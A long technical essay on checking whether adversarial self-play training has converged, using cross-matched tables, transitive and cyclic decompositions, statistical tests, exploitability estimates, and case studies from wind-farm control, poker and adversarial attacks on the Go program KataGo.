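Requiring a Nash equilibrium is often unrealistic because, as Jin and colleagues note, finding one is NP-hard in general when the score has many peaks and valleys. No efficient method is therefore likely to work for every such game. According to Mazumdar and colleagues, small changes to the players' rewards also typically leave the character of local equilibria unchanged, so a slightly inaccurate simulator need not ruin the result.

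Methods with only local guarantees can still produce good results. Liu and Pavel trained an image generator against a network that tries to tell its pictures from real ones. With six levels of reasoning, the generator scored 10.2 on a standard measure of the difference between generated and real pictures, compared with 21.7 for the same network with an ordinary optimiser. But good results are easier to confirm for pictures, which people can judge directly, than for a defender, who has to worry about attacks that never came up in training.

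No theorem here limits how much a player could gain by leaving a local equilibrium. If the higher peak in the two-peak game were replaced with one of height 101 at x = 20, an attacker that starts at x = 1 would produce exactly the same training log as before but would miss a gain of 100. A measure based on small changes would not detect the missed gain. *ApproxED* (Martin and Sandholm, 2023) describes an earlier method that estimates exploitability by letting each side take one gradient step. At (0, 0) that estimate is zero, but the true exploitability is 0.5, and calculating it requires global best responses.

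The consequences depend on which side has stalled. If the defender is stuck on a poor policy, the attacker's high score reveals the weakness. If the attacker is stuck, its score makes the defence look better than it is, and the defender is not trained to counter the attack that the attacker missed. Researchers suspect that some attackers trained against Go programs got stuck in this way.

A local equilibrium may therefore be good enough for an engineer who wants a policy that works against opponents like those in training, such as one for merging a car into ordinary traffic. But it is weak evidence that a defence is secure, because a real attacker may start from a completely different policy.

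## Cross-matched tables and how to read them

A training score measures a policy only against its opponent at the time. An engineer who has saved the policies from every round can learn more by playing each attacker against each defender. The average scores go into a cross-matched table, with attackers as rows and defenders as columns. Ten rounds produce 100 pairings, which require many games but no further training.

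The method comes from evolutionary robotics. When two populations of robots evolve against each other, flat scores can mean that neither is improving or that both are improving at the same rate, as Simione and Nolfi (2019) explain in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*. Biologists call the second case the Red Queen effect. Cliff and Miller proposed in 1995 to test each generation against its opponents' ancestors. Nolfi and Floreano added opponents from later generations in 1998 and called the result a master tournament.

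### What each part of the table contains

| Part of the table | Scores in it |
|---|---|
| Diagonal | attacker and defender from the same round |
| Cells just below the diagonal | each attacker against the defender it trained against |
| Cells just above the diagonal | each defender against the attacker it trained against |
| Row | one attacker against all defenders |
| Column | one defender against all attackers |
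| Lower-left half | attackers against defenders from earlier rounds |
| Upper-right half | attackers against defenders from later rounds |

This layout assumes the level recursion. If the sides take turns instead, one of the training pairs is on the diagonal. Suppose each new defender trains against the previous round's attacker, and that round's attacker then trains against the new defender. In matching pennies, the diagonal would be flat only because the attacker always trains last and so wins every game there, while both sides would keep switching between heads and tails.

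The highest score in a column belongs to the best known attack on that defender. If it is higher than the score on the diagonal, the attacker from that round could gain by switching to that attack, so the diagonal pair is not an equilibrium. Likewise, the lowest score in a row belongs to the best known defence against that attacker.

When both sides improve steadily, scores rise down each column, because later attackers are stronger, and fall from left to right along each row, because later defenders are stronger. Scores along the diagonal may not change. Simione and Nolfi found roughly this pattern with simulated predator and prey robots that evolved for 150,000 generations. The last predators scored about 0.25 against prey of their own generation, but about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000. The last prey scored about 0.75 against predators of their own generation and 0.9 against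 the old ones.

Progress against earlier opponents doesn't guarantee progress against later ones. According to Simione and Nolfi, an earlier experiment by Nolfi and Floreano trained robots against an archive of all past opponents. The robots kept improving against the archive but were less effective in the end than robots trained without it. An engineer should therefore check both halves of the table. Scores that rise down a column even above the diagonal are more encouraging, because those attackers had never trained against the later defenders.

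Forgetting appears as a row in which a late attacker beats recent defenders but loses to old ones that earlier attackers could beat. In a cycle, rows and columns repeat after a few rounds, and high and low scores form stripes parallel to the diagonal. Simione and Nolfi also ran a plain evolutionary method without their safeguards against specialising on current opponents. The robots it produced kept changing but showed no sustained progress against earlier or later opponents.

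Row averages can hide the results of individual matches. *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (2011) gives the example of a policy that defeats 499 of 500 opponents and another that defeats 498. The first has the better average even if it loses to the second. A dominance tournament instead counts a policy as progress only if it beats every earlier policy that counted as progress.

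### Two tables with the same diagonal

Suppose the attacker and defender both learn to play rock in the first round of training, paper in the second, scissors in the third and rock again in the fourth. Each attacker after the first beats the defender from the round before. A win for the attacker scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0.

| Attacker's score | D_0 rock | D_1 paper | D_2 scissors | D_3 rock |
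|---|---|---|---|---|
| A_0 rock | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| A_1 paper | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| A_2 scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| A_3 rock | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Every diagonal cell is 0, which is also the game value. Every row contains a −1 and every column a 1, so every policy loses to some other policy in the table. An engineer who looked only at same-round scores would miss this and might conclude that both sides had reached an equilibrium in round 0. The cells just below the diagonal all contain 1, so each new attacker still gains a full point by retraining. The last row repeats the first because training has returned to its starting point.

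In the next table, the attacker's score is its skill level minus the defender's. The policies from rounds 0 to 3 have skill levels of 0, 2, 3 and 3 for both attacker and defender.

| Attacker's score | D_0 skill 0 | D_1 skill 2 | D_2 skill 3 | D_3 skill 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A_0 skill 0 | 0 | −2 | −3 | −3 |
| A_1 skill 2 | 2 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| A_2 skill 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A_3 skill 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

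The diagonal is the same, but the cells just below it fall from 2 to 1 to 0. The last two rows match, as do the last two columns, and no attacker in the table does better than A_3 against D_3. If 3 is the highest skill the game allows, A_3 and D_3 form an equilibrium. If a skill of 10 is possible and both learners have stalled at 3, the table is the same, so no calculation on its 16 numbers can distinguish the two cases.

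### What no table can show

If a table includes a policy that does better against one member of a pair than the other member does, the pair is not an equilibrium. Finding no such policy doesn't prove that the pair is an equilibrium, because the table includes only trained policies and an untrained one might do better. The power-grid results, for example, included no row for an attacker trained against the strongest defender.

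A short table can also make a cycle look like progress. If the rock-paper-scissors sequence had stopped after round 1, the table would have shown paper beating rock and resembled the start of the skill table. In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) point out that in any finite set of players, one that seems strictly worse than another may belong to a cycle whose remaining members are missing.

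### Splitting a table into ratings and a remainder

Large tables are hard to read by eye. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, describe a way to split one into a transitive part, which a single rating per player can explain, and a cyclic part, which it can't. The simplest version applies when both sides choose from the same policies and swapping them reverses the score, as in the two tables above. Each policy's rating r_i is the average of its row, and

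score of i against j = (r_i − r_j) + cyclic part.

The ratings in the skill table are −2, 0, 1 and 1. Their differences reproduce every score, so the cyclic part is zero. If the other table contained only rock, paper and scissors, all its ratings would be 0 and the whole table would be cyclic.

The fourth round adds a second rock, so paper now averages 1/4 and scissors −1/4, as though paper were the better choice. Measured by squared scores, the table is now 10% transitive and 90% cyclic, although the game has not changed. Whenever training slows down, rounds that return nearly the same policy will distort ratings in this way.

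Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging as a remedy in 2018. It treats the table as a game, finds the equilibrium with the most evenly spread probabilities, and weights each opponent by its probability. The two copies of rock get a weight of 1/6 each, and paper and scissors get 1/3 each. Every policy then averages 0, as it would without the extra copy.

An attacker and a defender usually choose from different policies. For such tables, the 2018 paper subtracts an average strength for each row and an average difficulty for each column, which leaves

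remainder = score − row average − column average + overall average.

In the earlier gate game, where best responses cycle, this gives a remainder of 1.25 or −1.25 in every cell. The remainders are the same in the version where the north gate leads to a treasury, but best responses there settle after two rounds because striking north is profitable enough to outweigh the remainder. A large remainder therefore means only that one number per policy cannot explain the scores. To find out whether best responses cycle, the engineer has to follow the highest score in each column and the lowest in each row.

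Tables of win rates need one more step, because a rise from 50% to 60% and a rise from 90% to 100% are not equally hard. Balduzzi and colleagues first convert each win rate p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). If the cyclic part of the converted table is zero, Elo ratings, the system used in chess, predict every win rate exactly. It was not zero for one set of Go programs, in which one version of AlphaGo beat a second in 70% of games, the second always beat the program Zen, and Zen beat the first in 60%. Elo ratings predicted the wrong favourite in two of these three pairings.

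The 2019 paper extends the split from tables to all policies that a network can represent. Every symmetric zero-sum game of this kind is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic game, and in the cyclic game each policy averages zero against all the others. The extension is theoretical, since nobody can average over every possible network.

### When the cyclic part contains no cycle

Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) later found, in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, that the split can indicate cycles in tables that have none. They study three players with a clear order of strength and no cycle. The first narrowly beats both others, and the second easily beats the third. Suppose the first wins 55% of its games against each opponent, and the second wins 95% against the third. The second player then averages 70% and the first only 55%, so Elo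 ranks the second player higher. The split also leaves a large remainder in the log-odds, which is wrongly read as a cycle.

Bertrand and colleagues therefore break the log-odds table into pieces, each either entirely transitive or cyclic, and prove that at most one piece is transitive. This method ranks the three players correctly. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) shows that it can still fail in rare cases, when the pieces of a perfectly transitive table are all cyclic. Whether a table contains a cycle depends only on who beats whom, but splitting each score into a sum can change which player appears to win.

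For the few dozen policies of a typical training run, a direct search is safer. If there are no draws, any cycle in a symmetric table implies a cycle of three, so the engineer only needs to look for triples in which each policy beats the next and the last beats the first. To search an attacker-defender table this way, the engineer can first treat the attacker and defender from each round as a single player and have every two players meet twice, with the roles reversed the second time. In the gate game, the level-2 player then beats the level-1 player by 2 points, level 3 beats level 2 by 2, level 4 beats level 3 by 3, and level 1 beats level 4 by 3.

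### Cycles that shrink as players improve

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) sorts policies into layers instead of rating them. The method finds the most evenly spread equilibrium of the table, takes all the policies it uses as the top layer, then removes them and repeats. A policy's layer indicates its strength, and the size of a layer indicates how much cycling there is at that strength. All four policies in the rock-paper-scissors table fall into one layer. The skill table has three layers: the two policies of skill 3 at the top, then skill 2, then skill 0.

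Czarnecki and colleagues applied this to games such as Connect Four, tic-tac-toe and a small version of Go, with about 1,000 players per game, mostly search programs of varying depth. The layers were small at the top and bottom and large in the middle, like a spinning top. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the same shape in human chess, where cycling was most common at ratings of 1300 to 1700.

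Cycles in the early rounds might be a passing phase if attack-and-defence games had this shape, but games designed by theorists often do not. In Blotto, where players divide troops among battlefields, the layers kept growing as players got stronger, because a stronger player has to mix more allocations to stay unpredictable. Guarding several gates with a limited number of guards is arguably closer to Blotto than to chess.

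The same paper tested how many past opponents a learner needs to escape cycles. The learner started with a group of the weakest players in each table and repeatedly replaced the oldest with one that beat the group on average. Small groups cycled in all the games that people play for fun, while groups above a critical size nearly always reached the strongest player. Because the learner picked each new player from the table, it could never miss an improvement there, so the experiment measured cycling but not stalled learning.

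Czarnecki and colleagues also proved that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 policies. The policies in their proof use their early stones to signal an identification number to each other, then win or resign according to a prearranged table. Few learners would come across such policies, so the existence of long cycles in a game is weak evidence that training in it will cycle.

### Noise in the cells

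Each score in a real table is an average over a limited number of games. When the win rate is near 50%, an average over 100 games has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so chance alone can easily make neighbouring cells differ by 10 points.

Noise mostly inflates the cyclic part. As *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) explains, a symmetric table of m players contains m(m − 1)/2 independent scores, of which (m − 1)(m − 2)/2 belong to the cyclic part. With ten players, the table has 45 scores. Ratings can account for only 9 of them, and the other 36 belong to the cyclic part. If the noise is the same everywhere, about 80% of its variance ends up there, so a perfectly transitive game will seem to have cycles.

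*Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) gives a test for whether the cyclic part exceeds this noise. For each pair, the test subtracts the difference in fitted ratings from the average score, squares the result, and multiplies it by the number of games the pair played. It then adds up these values over all pairs. For ten players who have all met, with normally distributed noise of variance σ², the total averages 36σ² if the game has no cyclic structure, and exceeds about 51σ² only 5% of the time. The test has the same limitation as the split, since a significant result may reflect scores that aren't additive rather than a true cycle. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) separates the two parts for games that end only in wins and losses.

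Singh and Davidov also prove that the test cannot detect anything if the pairs that have met form a chain. If an engineer plays each round's player only against the previous round's player, ratings can fit any results, and the total is exactly zero. For example, rock followed by paper and then scissors looks like steady progress because each beats the one before it, and only a match between scissors and rock would reveal the cycle.

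Picking the best cell causes another error. Suppose ten attackers are equally good against some defender and each plays 100 games. The highest of the ten scores will be about 8 points too high on average, because it was picked for being the highest. Before concluding that this attacker does better against the defender than the defender's usual opponent does, the engineer should test the pairing again with new games.

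### Why "no significant difference" does not mean equal

Researchers often cite the lack of a significant difference between the last policies as evidence that training has levelled off, but a test can miss a real difference when there are too few games. For example, if one attacker has a true win rate of 50% and another has 55%, and each plays 100 games, a standard test at the 5% level will miss the difference about nine times out of ten.

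Simione and Nolfi's results on the duration of progress depend on tests of this kind. By their criterion, predators made progress against later opponents until generation 80,000 and prey until generation 120,000, after which the differences were no longer significant. Each condition had five independent runs. If the tests treated the compared groups as independent, they would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 1.7 times the standard deviation between runs. Smaller improvements may well have continued after these generations without the tests detecting them.

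An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The engineer first chooses a margin, such as 5 percentage points, below which a difference would not matter. The two win rates count as equal only if the data rule out a difference larger than the margin in either direction. In practice, the 90% confidence interval for the difference has to lie entirely within the margin, which corresponds to a test at the 5% level. For two policies with the same true win rate p and a margin of δ, the number of games each one needs is about

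2p(1 − p) × (1.645 + 1.282)² / δ².

The 1.645 comes from the 5% significance level and the 1.282 from requiring the test to succeed 80% of the time. With p near one half, the formula gives the following values.

| Margin | Games for each policy |
|---|---|
| 10 points | about 430 |
| 5 points | about 1,700 |
| 2 points | about 10,700 |
| 1 point | about 42,800 |

If the true rates differ slightly, the test needs still more games. With 100 games each, the 90% interval extends almost 12 points either side, so it cannot fit within a margin of 5 points. Giving both policies the same starting conditions can reduce the number of games needed, because much of the luck cancels out when the engineer subtracts one score from the other.

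### Noise between training runs

More games reduce the uncertainty about the policies in the table, but they don't reduce the uncertainty about the training method. A second run with different random initial weights, or a different random seed, may produce quite different policies. If s is the standard deviation between runs and g the standard deviation between games, the standard error of a method's average score over R runs with n games each is

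√(s²/R + g²/(Rn)).

Suppose s is 5 points and g is 50 points, the value for single games at a win rate of one half. One run tested over 10,000 games has a standard error of about 5.0 points, nearly all of it from variation between runs. Five runs tested over 100 games each have a standard error of about 3.2 points, with a twentieth as many games in total.

One run is enough to show that a particular attacker beats a particular defender, but researchers need several runs of each training schedule to show that one produces better defenders than another.

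### A wind farm with a dishonest sensor

*Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (Quick, Nilsen and colleagues, 2026) compared three training schedules and used cross-matched tables to judge which had converged. The study simulated two turbines, one behind the other, in wind from roughly the west at 6 to 7 metres per second. The upstream turbine leaves a wake of slower air that reduces the downstream turbine's power. A controller can turn the upstream turbine slightly away from the wind, which reduces its own power somewhat but steers the wake aside.

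The controller's reward is the farm's fractional gain in power over a baseline that never steers, so a reward of 0.1 means 10% more power. The adversary falsifies the sensor readings and receives the negative of this reward, which makes the game zero-sum. It can shift the wind-speed readings by up to 4 metres per second, the wind direction by up to 10 degrees, the turbines' measured angles by up to 20 degrees and their power readings by up to 0.5 megawatts. Each error can change by at most a tenth of its limit per step. The adversary receives the true state of the farm, while the controller receives only the current falsified readings and the ten previous ones.

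The three schedules differ in which opponents a policy trains against:

- **Arms Race:** each controller trains only against the latest adversary, and the next adversary then trains against that controller. This is training in rounds with the sides taking turns.
- **Synthetic Self Play:** the schedule is similar, but each controller trains against all earlier adversaries and ordinary random sensor noise, in equal proportions.
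- **Self-Play:** the controller and the adversary learn at the same time.

A round lasted 250,000 steps in every schedule, and all the networks had two hidden layers of 128 units. Quick and colleagues then played each schedule's controllers against its adversaries. They added one setting without sensor errors, one with random noise, and an expert controller that calculates its angles from a simulation of the farm. Each table cell is an average over five episodes of 200 control steps, and every cell uses the same five wind conditions.

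The Arms Race table shows clear forgetting. The controller from round 6 could no longer cope with ordinary noise, and the one from round 9 did poorly even with unaltered sensor readings. The adversaries forgot too, as those from later Arms Race and Synthetic Self Play rounds harmed the expert controller less than the first ones did. The Arms Race adversaries also beat most of the controllers from their own round. This is partly due to the schedule, since each adversary had just finished training against that controller.

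### Testing the rule that a flat diagonal means convergence

Quick and colleagues plotted the diagonal of each table because "a plateau should indicate convergence". By this rule, Self-Play had converged to a state in which the adversary dominates the controller, but the other two schedules had not converged. The researchers consider it likely that none of the three would ever truly converge.

The rule fails in simple games. The rock-paper-scissors table has a flat diagonal, but none of its pairs is an equilibrium. The same is true of matching pennies when the sides take turns. In the skill table, the diagonal is flat from the start even though both sides are still improving. These examples do not show whether the rule also failed on the wind farm.

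In the paper's comparison between schedules, the Arms Race controller from round 7 produced 15.76% more power than the baseline under attack from the Self-Play adversary from round 6. If that adversary was holding its own schedule's controller at or below the baseline, as "dominating" suggests, the Self-Play controller could have gained at least 15.76 percentage points by switching to the Arms Race controller's policy, so the Self-Play pair from that round was not an equilibrium. The same holds for the later pairs on the plateau if their adversaries behaved similarly.

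The two controllers had networks of the same size and saw the same sensor readings. The Self-Play network could therefore have represented the better policy, so the Self-Play controller and its adversary were not at an equilibrium, even within the policy class. By the definition used for plateaus, the controller's learning had stalled. The missing improvement was not visible in the controller's score on the diagonal, and it would not have been visible in a table made only from Self-Play policies unless one of them already had the improvement.

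The gain is unlikely to be due to one favorable pairing. Quick and colleagues also selected the strongest controller and adversary from each schedule and played them against each other. The selected Arms Race controller gained at least 7.9% against every adversary, including the one from Self-Play. The other controllers' worst results were losses of 32% and 39%, the larger for a controller trained only with random noise. The 7.9% may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the controller by its average performance against all the adversaries and used the same five wind conditions throughout.

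Comparing across schedules also changed the ranking of the adversaries. The strongest adversary in the final comparison came from the Arms Race. Self-Play's adversaries had done the most harm to the expert, and had looked by far the strongest when each schedule's adversaries faced controllers from the same schedule. They may have looked strong there partly because Self-Play's controllers were weak.

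It's harder to say which schedule is best. Each cell has only five episodes, and a 95% confidence interval from five independent values extends about 2.8 standard errors on either side of the mean. Even with thousands of episodes, the comparison would depend on the particular training runs, and Quick and colleagues warn that other random seeds would almost certainly give different results. The finding about the plateau doesn't depend on which schedule is better on average, because one controller that beats the adversary is enough to rule out an equilibrium.

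## Exploitability and the test with a newly trained opponent

A table of saved policies can't rule out a better policy that nobody has trained. An engineer can look for one by freezing a final policy, training a new opponent against it, and measuring how much that opponent gains.

### A bracket around the game value

Let u(A, D) be the score of attacker A against defender D in a zero-sum game. Two further scores describe how good each policy is at worst:

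- L is A's score against the defender that is best at stopping it.
- U is the score of the best possible attacker against D.

The game value v always lies between L and U. To see why, take an equilibrium attacker A* and an equilibrium defender D*, so that u(A*, D*) = v. Then

L ≤ u(A, D*) ≤ v ≤ u(A*, D) ≤ U.

L is A's lowest score against any defender, so it is at most A's score against D*. That score is at most v, because A* is a best response to D* and scores v against it. Similarly, A* scores at least v against D, because D* is a best response to A*. U is the highest score any attacker, including A*, gets against D, so U is also at least v.

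The width of the bracket is NashConv:

NashConv = U − L = [U − u(A, D)] + [u(A, D) − L].

The two terms are what the attacking side and the defending side could each gain by switching to a best response. NashConv is their sum, and exploitability is their average. The score u(A, D) cancels in the sum, so the width can't be calculated from a training log that records only this score. The gate game is an example of how weakly the score and the width are related.

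| Attacker | Defender | Score | L | U | NashConv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| always strikes north | coin toss | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| always strikes north | equilibrium | 0.2 | −1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| softened, temperature 2 | softened, temperature 2 | 0.216 | −0.034 | 0.282 | 0.316 |
| equilibrium | equilibrium | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

In the second row, the score equals the game value, but the bracket is almost as wide as in the first row, entirely because of the attacker's weakness. Someone who only wants to deploy the defender needs only U, since it limits what any attacker can achieve against the defender.

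*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) defines the two measures this way, but usage varies. Martin and Sandholm use "exploitability" for the whole sum, which other researchers call the duality gap, so studies can report figures that differ by a factor of two for the same pair of policies. Outside zero-sum games, the two gains are still defined, but the bracket no longer holds.

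### Why a learned best response understates the gap

In a small game, a computer can find L and U exactly by working backwards from the end. At each of the responding player's turns, the program weights the possible hidden states by their probability under the frozen policy, then picks the action with the best average result. This took Timbers and colleagues 30 microseconds for Leduc poker, a toy game with six cards. Two-player limit Texas hold'em has about 10^14 decision points, which makes an exact calculation barely feasible. The no-limit version has about 10^160, too many for an exact calculation.

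In larger games, researchers freeze the policy and use reinforcement learning to train a new opponent, the tester, against it. The tester can score at most U when it attacks D, and it can hold A to no less than L when it defends, so the estimated width is never greater than the true width.

A small estimate may mean that the pair is close to an equilibrium or that the tester is weak. Suppose the attacker always strikes north, the defender tosses a coin, and neither tester finds an improvement. Both ends of the estimated bracket are then 0.5 and the estimated NashConv is zero, although the true NashConv is 1.5 and the game value of 0.2 lies outside the estimated bracket. A tester at a local equilibrium can fail this way however long it trains.

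The rule applies to the tester's true score. The measured score of the best of several testers tends to be too high, as with the best cell in a cross-matched table, so the engineer should score that tester again in new games.

### Poker opponents with known weaknesses

Timbers and colleagues measured how much exploitability a good tester fails to find. Their tester learns with a neural network and a tree search, much like AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go. The search uses the frozen opponent's policy to infer which cards the opponent probably holds, without access to the actual cards.

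The researchers compared the test with a newly trained opponent to local best response, an older method from poker research. Local best response looks a short way ahead, then scores the position with a hand-written rule that assumes the opponent will only call from then on. The researchers ran both methods on two-player no-limit hold'em with a reduced set of bets, against opponents simple enough that the true NashConv can be calculated by hand. For example, a player who always folds loses half a big blind in one seat and a whole one in the other, so the NashConv is 1.5 big blinds.

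| Game and frozen opponent | True NashConv | Learned response | Local best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc, random | 4.74 | 4.07 (86%) | |
| Leduc, trained agent | 4.78 | 4.46 (93%) | |
| Hold'em, always folds | 1.50 | 1.50 (100%) | 1.50 (99.7%) |
| Hold'em, always calls | 2.33 | 1.61 (69%) | 2.31 (99%) |
| Hold'em, random | 8.80 | 8.71 (99%) | 5.69 (65%) |

Neither tester is better against every opponent. Local best response does well against the player who always calls because its built-in assumption is true of that player. It does worse against the random player because beating that player takes planning over several moves. Taking the higher of the two estimates would have recovered about 99% or more for every hold'em opponent.

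The shortfall also depends on details of the tester. In Leduc, the same learned method recovered 99.6% against the random player when it stored its estimates in a table instead of a network. Local best response sometimes did worse when it had more bet sizes to choose from, although it could have ignored the extra ones.

The trained Leduc agent shows why researchers measure exploitability. It had learned with a standard policy-gradient method, and it lost a moderate 0.72 a game to an opponent very close to equilibrium. But its NashConv of 4.78 means that a best response would win 2.39 a game from it, averaged over the two seats, so the near-equilibrium opponent won only about 30% as much as a best response would. The agent was slightly more exploitable than a player who acts at random.

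A near-equilibrium player is hard to beat but poor at exposing an opponent's weaknesses. Timbers and colleagues compare it to a random player in rock-paper-scissors, who only breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock. An engineer who tests a defence against the strongest available attacker may therefore miss most of its weakness.

### Calibrating the tester

The engineer can calibrate a tester on opponents with known weaknesses before relying on it. If the tester recovers 95% of an opponent's known exploitability, a low estimate for a new policy is more believable than if it recovers 40%. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) uses the same fraction to grade a poker agent that learns to exploit weak opponents. A score of 1 means that the agent wins as much as the exact best response would, and 0.5 means half as much.

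Dividing a new estimate by the calibration figure does not give the true exploitability. The figure varies even for one tester in one game, from 69% to 100% in the hold'em results. Opponents that always fold or always call also have crude weaknesses, while a policy trained over many rounds probably has subtler ones. Calibration is most informative when the tester fails, because a tester that can't beat an opponent with a known flaw can't be trusted to find unknown ones.

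Timbers and colleagues saw such a failure in chess. They trained an AlphaZero-style agent and saved it at intervals. The tester learned to beat the version from 50,000 training steps, but not those from 100,000 or later. The final agent was still far from perfect, since it could not beat the chess program Stockfish above level 5. They think the tester never won a game against the later versions at the start of its own training, and so had nothing to learn from. In a plot of the tester's results, the agent's exploitability would appear to drop to zero partway through the agent's training.

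### Measurements in self-play since 2025

For years, researchers could calculate exploitability exactly only in very small games. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé et al., 2025) provides exact calculations for five larger games, including a version of tic-tac-toe in which neither player sees the other's moves. Each game has between 6 and 27 million situations that a player can tell apart, and a calculation takes roughly 30 to 90 seconds.

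They used these tools in 7,000 training runs of seven algorithms. The methods based on fictitious play and double oracle, which are modeled on algorithms with convergence proofs, did not outperform ordinary policy-gradient methods with a well-tuned bonus for random play. The proofs apply only after enough exact best responses, whereas each run had 10 million steps in total. Rudolph and colleagues tested only the original version of each method, and preliminary experiments suggested that exploitability was still falling when the runs ended. In one game, several settings of PSRO found an equilibrium with some random seeds but not others.

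They also warn against calibrating only on tiny games, because large games require a different skill from both the tester and the policy under test. In Leduc poker, a learner meets the same few situations repeatedly and has to get the probabilities exactly right, while in a large game it has to play sensibly in situations it has never met.

Exact figures can also show whether a plateau is a stall. *Interventions in Closed-Loop Learning* (2026) counts a run as stalled only if exploitability at the last three checkpoints stays at 0.02 or more and varies by no more than 0.005. The researchers first checked their exploitability calculation on Kuhn poker, a three-card game with a known solution, and obtained 11/24 for random play and zero for an equilibrium. None of their eight runs of a standard equilibrium-finding algorithm qualified as stalled, because average exploitability fell from 0.016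 after 256 updates to 0.004 after 4,096. No runs qualified in a second experiment either, which used a different learning rule on Kuhn poker and six small matrix games. These learners stored their policies in tables, so the results are weak evidence about neural networks, but the criterion could be applied to any game in which exploitability can be measured.

In games where exploitability can't be calculated exactly, the current practice is to train new opponents against each policy, with the same training budget for every policy. In *NashDreamer*, Holeček and Lisý (2026) compared agents in two such games. For each seat, they trained ten opponents for 3,000 steps, played each opponent for 100,000 games and kept the best score, then added the scores for the two seats. Choosing the best of ten favours lucky scores, but over that many games this adds at most about 0.005 per seat if each game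 scores between −1 and 1.

Their new method reached an estimated NashConv of 0.17 in a 13-card bidding game, compared with 0.36 for the same learner without it. In a small version of Battleship, the method lowered the figure for a different learner from 1.02 to 0.82. Holeček and Lisý point out that such figures are comparable only at the same budget. Even then, a tester may recover a larger share of one agent's weakness than of another's. Variation as large as that in hold'em, where the share ranged from 69% to 100%, could by itself explain the Battleship gap but not the bidding-game gap. In the bidding game, head-to-head matches showed no difference between the agents, so a researcher who relied on matches would have missed the improvement.

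Another precaution is to use different kinds of testers. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) trains three testers for each policy and keeps the strongest. Two use different learning algorithms, and the third looks only one step ahead. This seems more useful than running one algorithm three times, because the two hold'em testers failed in such different ways.

A fall in estimated exploitability during training is harder to interpret. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) tested successive snapshots of Solly, an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, and the testers were less able to exploit each snapshot than the one before. Solly probably became more robust, but the chess tester's results fell in the same way, probably because that tester had stopped learning. Fan and Farina measured exploitability exactly in mid-sized games. For full-scale poker and the card game Dou Dizhu, they used matches against existing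 programs instead, because best responses are so hard to evaluate in those games.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method that takes less compute, searching for game situations in which the frozen agent plays badly instead of training an opponent. It can find weaknesses quickly, but these situations matter only if some opponent can bring them about.

### Adversarial policies in Go

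In Go, chess and other games where both players see everything, exploitability is uninformative. A perfect opponent beats every policy that makes a losing mistake, so a very strong player with one hidden flaw can be just as exploitable as one that always resigns. Timbers and colleagues suggest measuring how much training it takes to find a winning response.

Their own tester learned to beat a strong Go agent reliably, though learning took longer when the agent searched more deeply before each move. These wins depended on the computer's scoring rule. The tester steered games to a final position that the agent misjudged, and then both players passed. Human players would have removed the dead stones and given the agent the win, but the computer's rule counted them.

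This tester is an adversarial policy, meaning a policy trained to make one particular opponent fail. The best-known adversarial policies target KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier work had found adversarial policies against simulated humanoid robots, but these robots were below human ability, so it was unclear whether a superhuman program would have such weaknesses. Wang and colleagues then trained an attacker against a frozen KataGo network from 2022. The attacker could query the network to predict its replies, but had no access to its weights.

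One of their attackers won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which a hand-written rule could prevent. Another used what is now called the cyclic attack. It lets KataGo build a large ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring and captures all of it. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before a move, and Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman at 64 visits or more. The project website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that the cyclic attacker won 97.3% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

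The attacker beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, who themselves lose to KataGo, so the three form a cycle as in rock-paper-scissors. No rating system would have predicted the attacker's success, and KataGo, which had trained only against itself, had not learned to defend against such an opponent.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues tested whether training in rounds could remove the weakness. D_0 was the 2022 KataGo network and A_0 was the original cyclic attacker. The sides took turns training. D_1 trained against A_0, then A_1 trained against D_1, up to D_9 and A_9. Each new policy started from the previous policy on its side.

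In each round, the defender played 18% of its training games against the latest frozen attacker. It played the other 82% against itself to preserve its skill at ordinary Go. Training stopped when its win rate against the attacker levelled off. In the first round, this happened after 14 of the 61 GPU-days of training (a GPU-day is one day of work by a single Nvidia V100 processor). The researchers then chose a snapshot by hand, preferring one from a stable period with high win rates.

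The attackers had a looser stopping rule. Each trained against a defender whose search increased in steps, and stopped when it won most games at some target number of visits or used up its budget. The targets differed a good deal, with A_1 training against up to 1,024 visits and A_8 against only up to 16. Finding attacks took much more compute than learning to stop them, with 5,114 GPU-days for the nine attackers and 282 for the nine defenders.

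The cross-matched table looks like steady progress on both sides. With at least 16 visits, each defender usually beat the attacker it had trained against and all earlier ones. At 256 visits, the defenders won more than 95% of games against the attackers they had trained on. The attackers also did well against earlier defenders. The defenders could still beat earlier attackers because their training data included games from all the earlier rounds. The attackers had discarded their data from earlier rounds, so their newer attacks must also work on older defenders.

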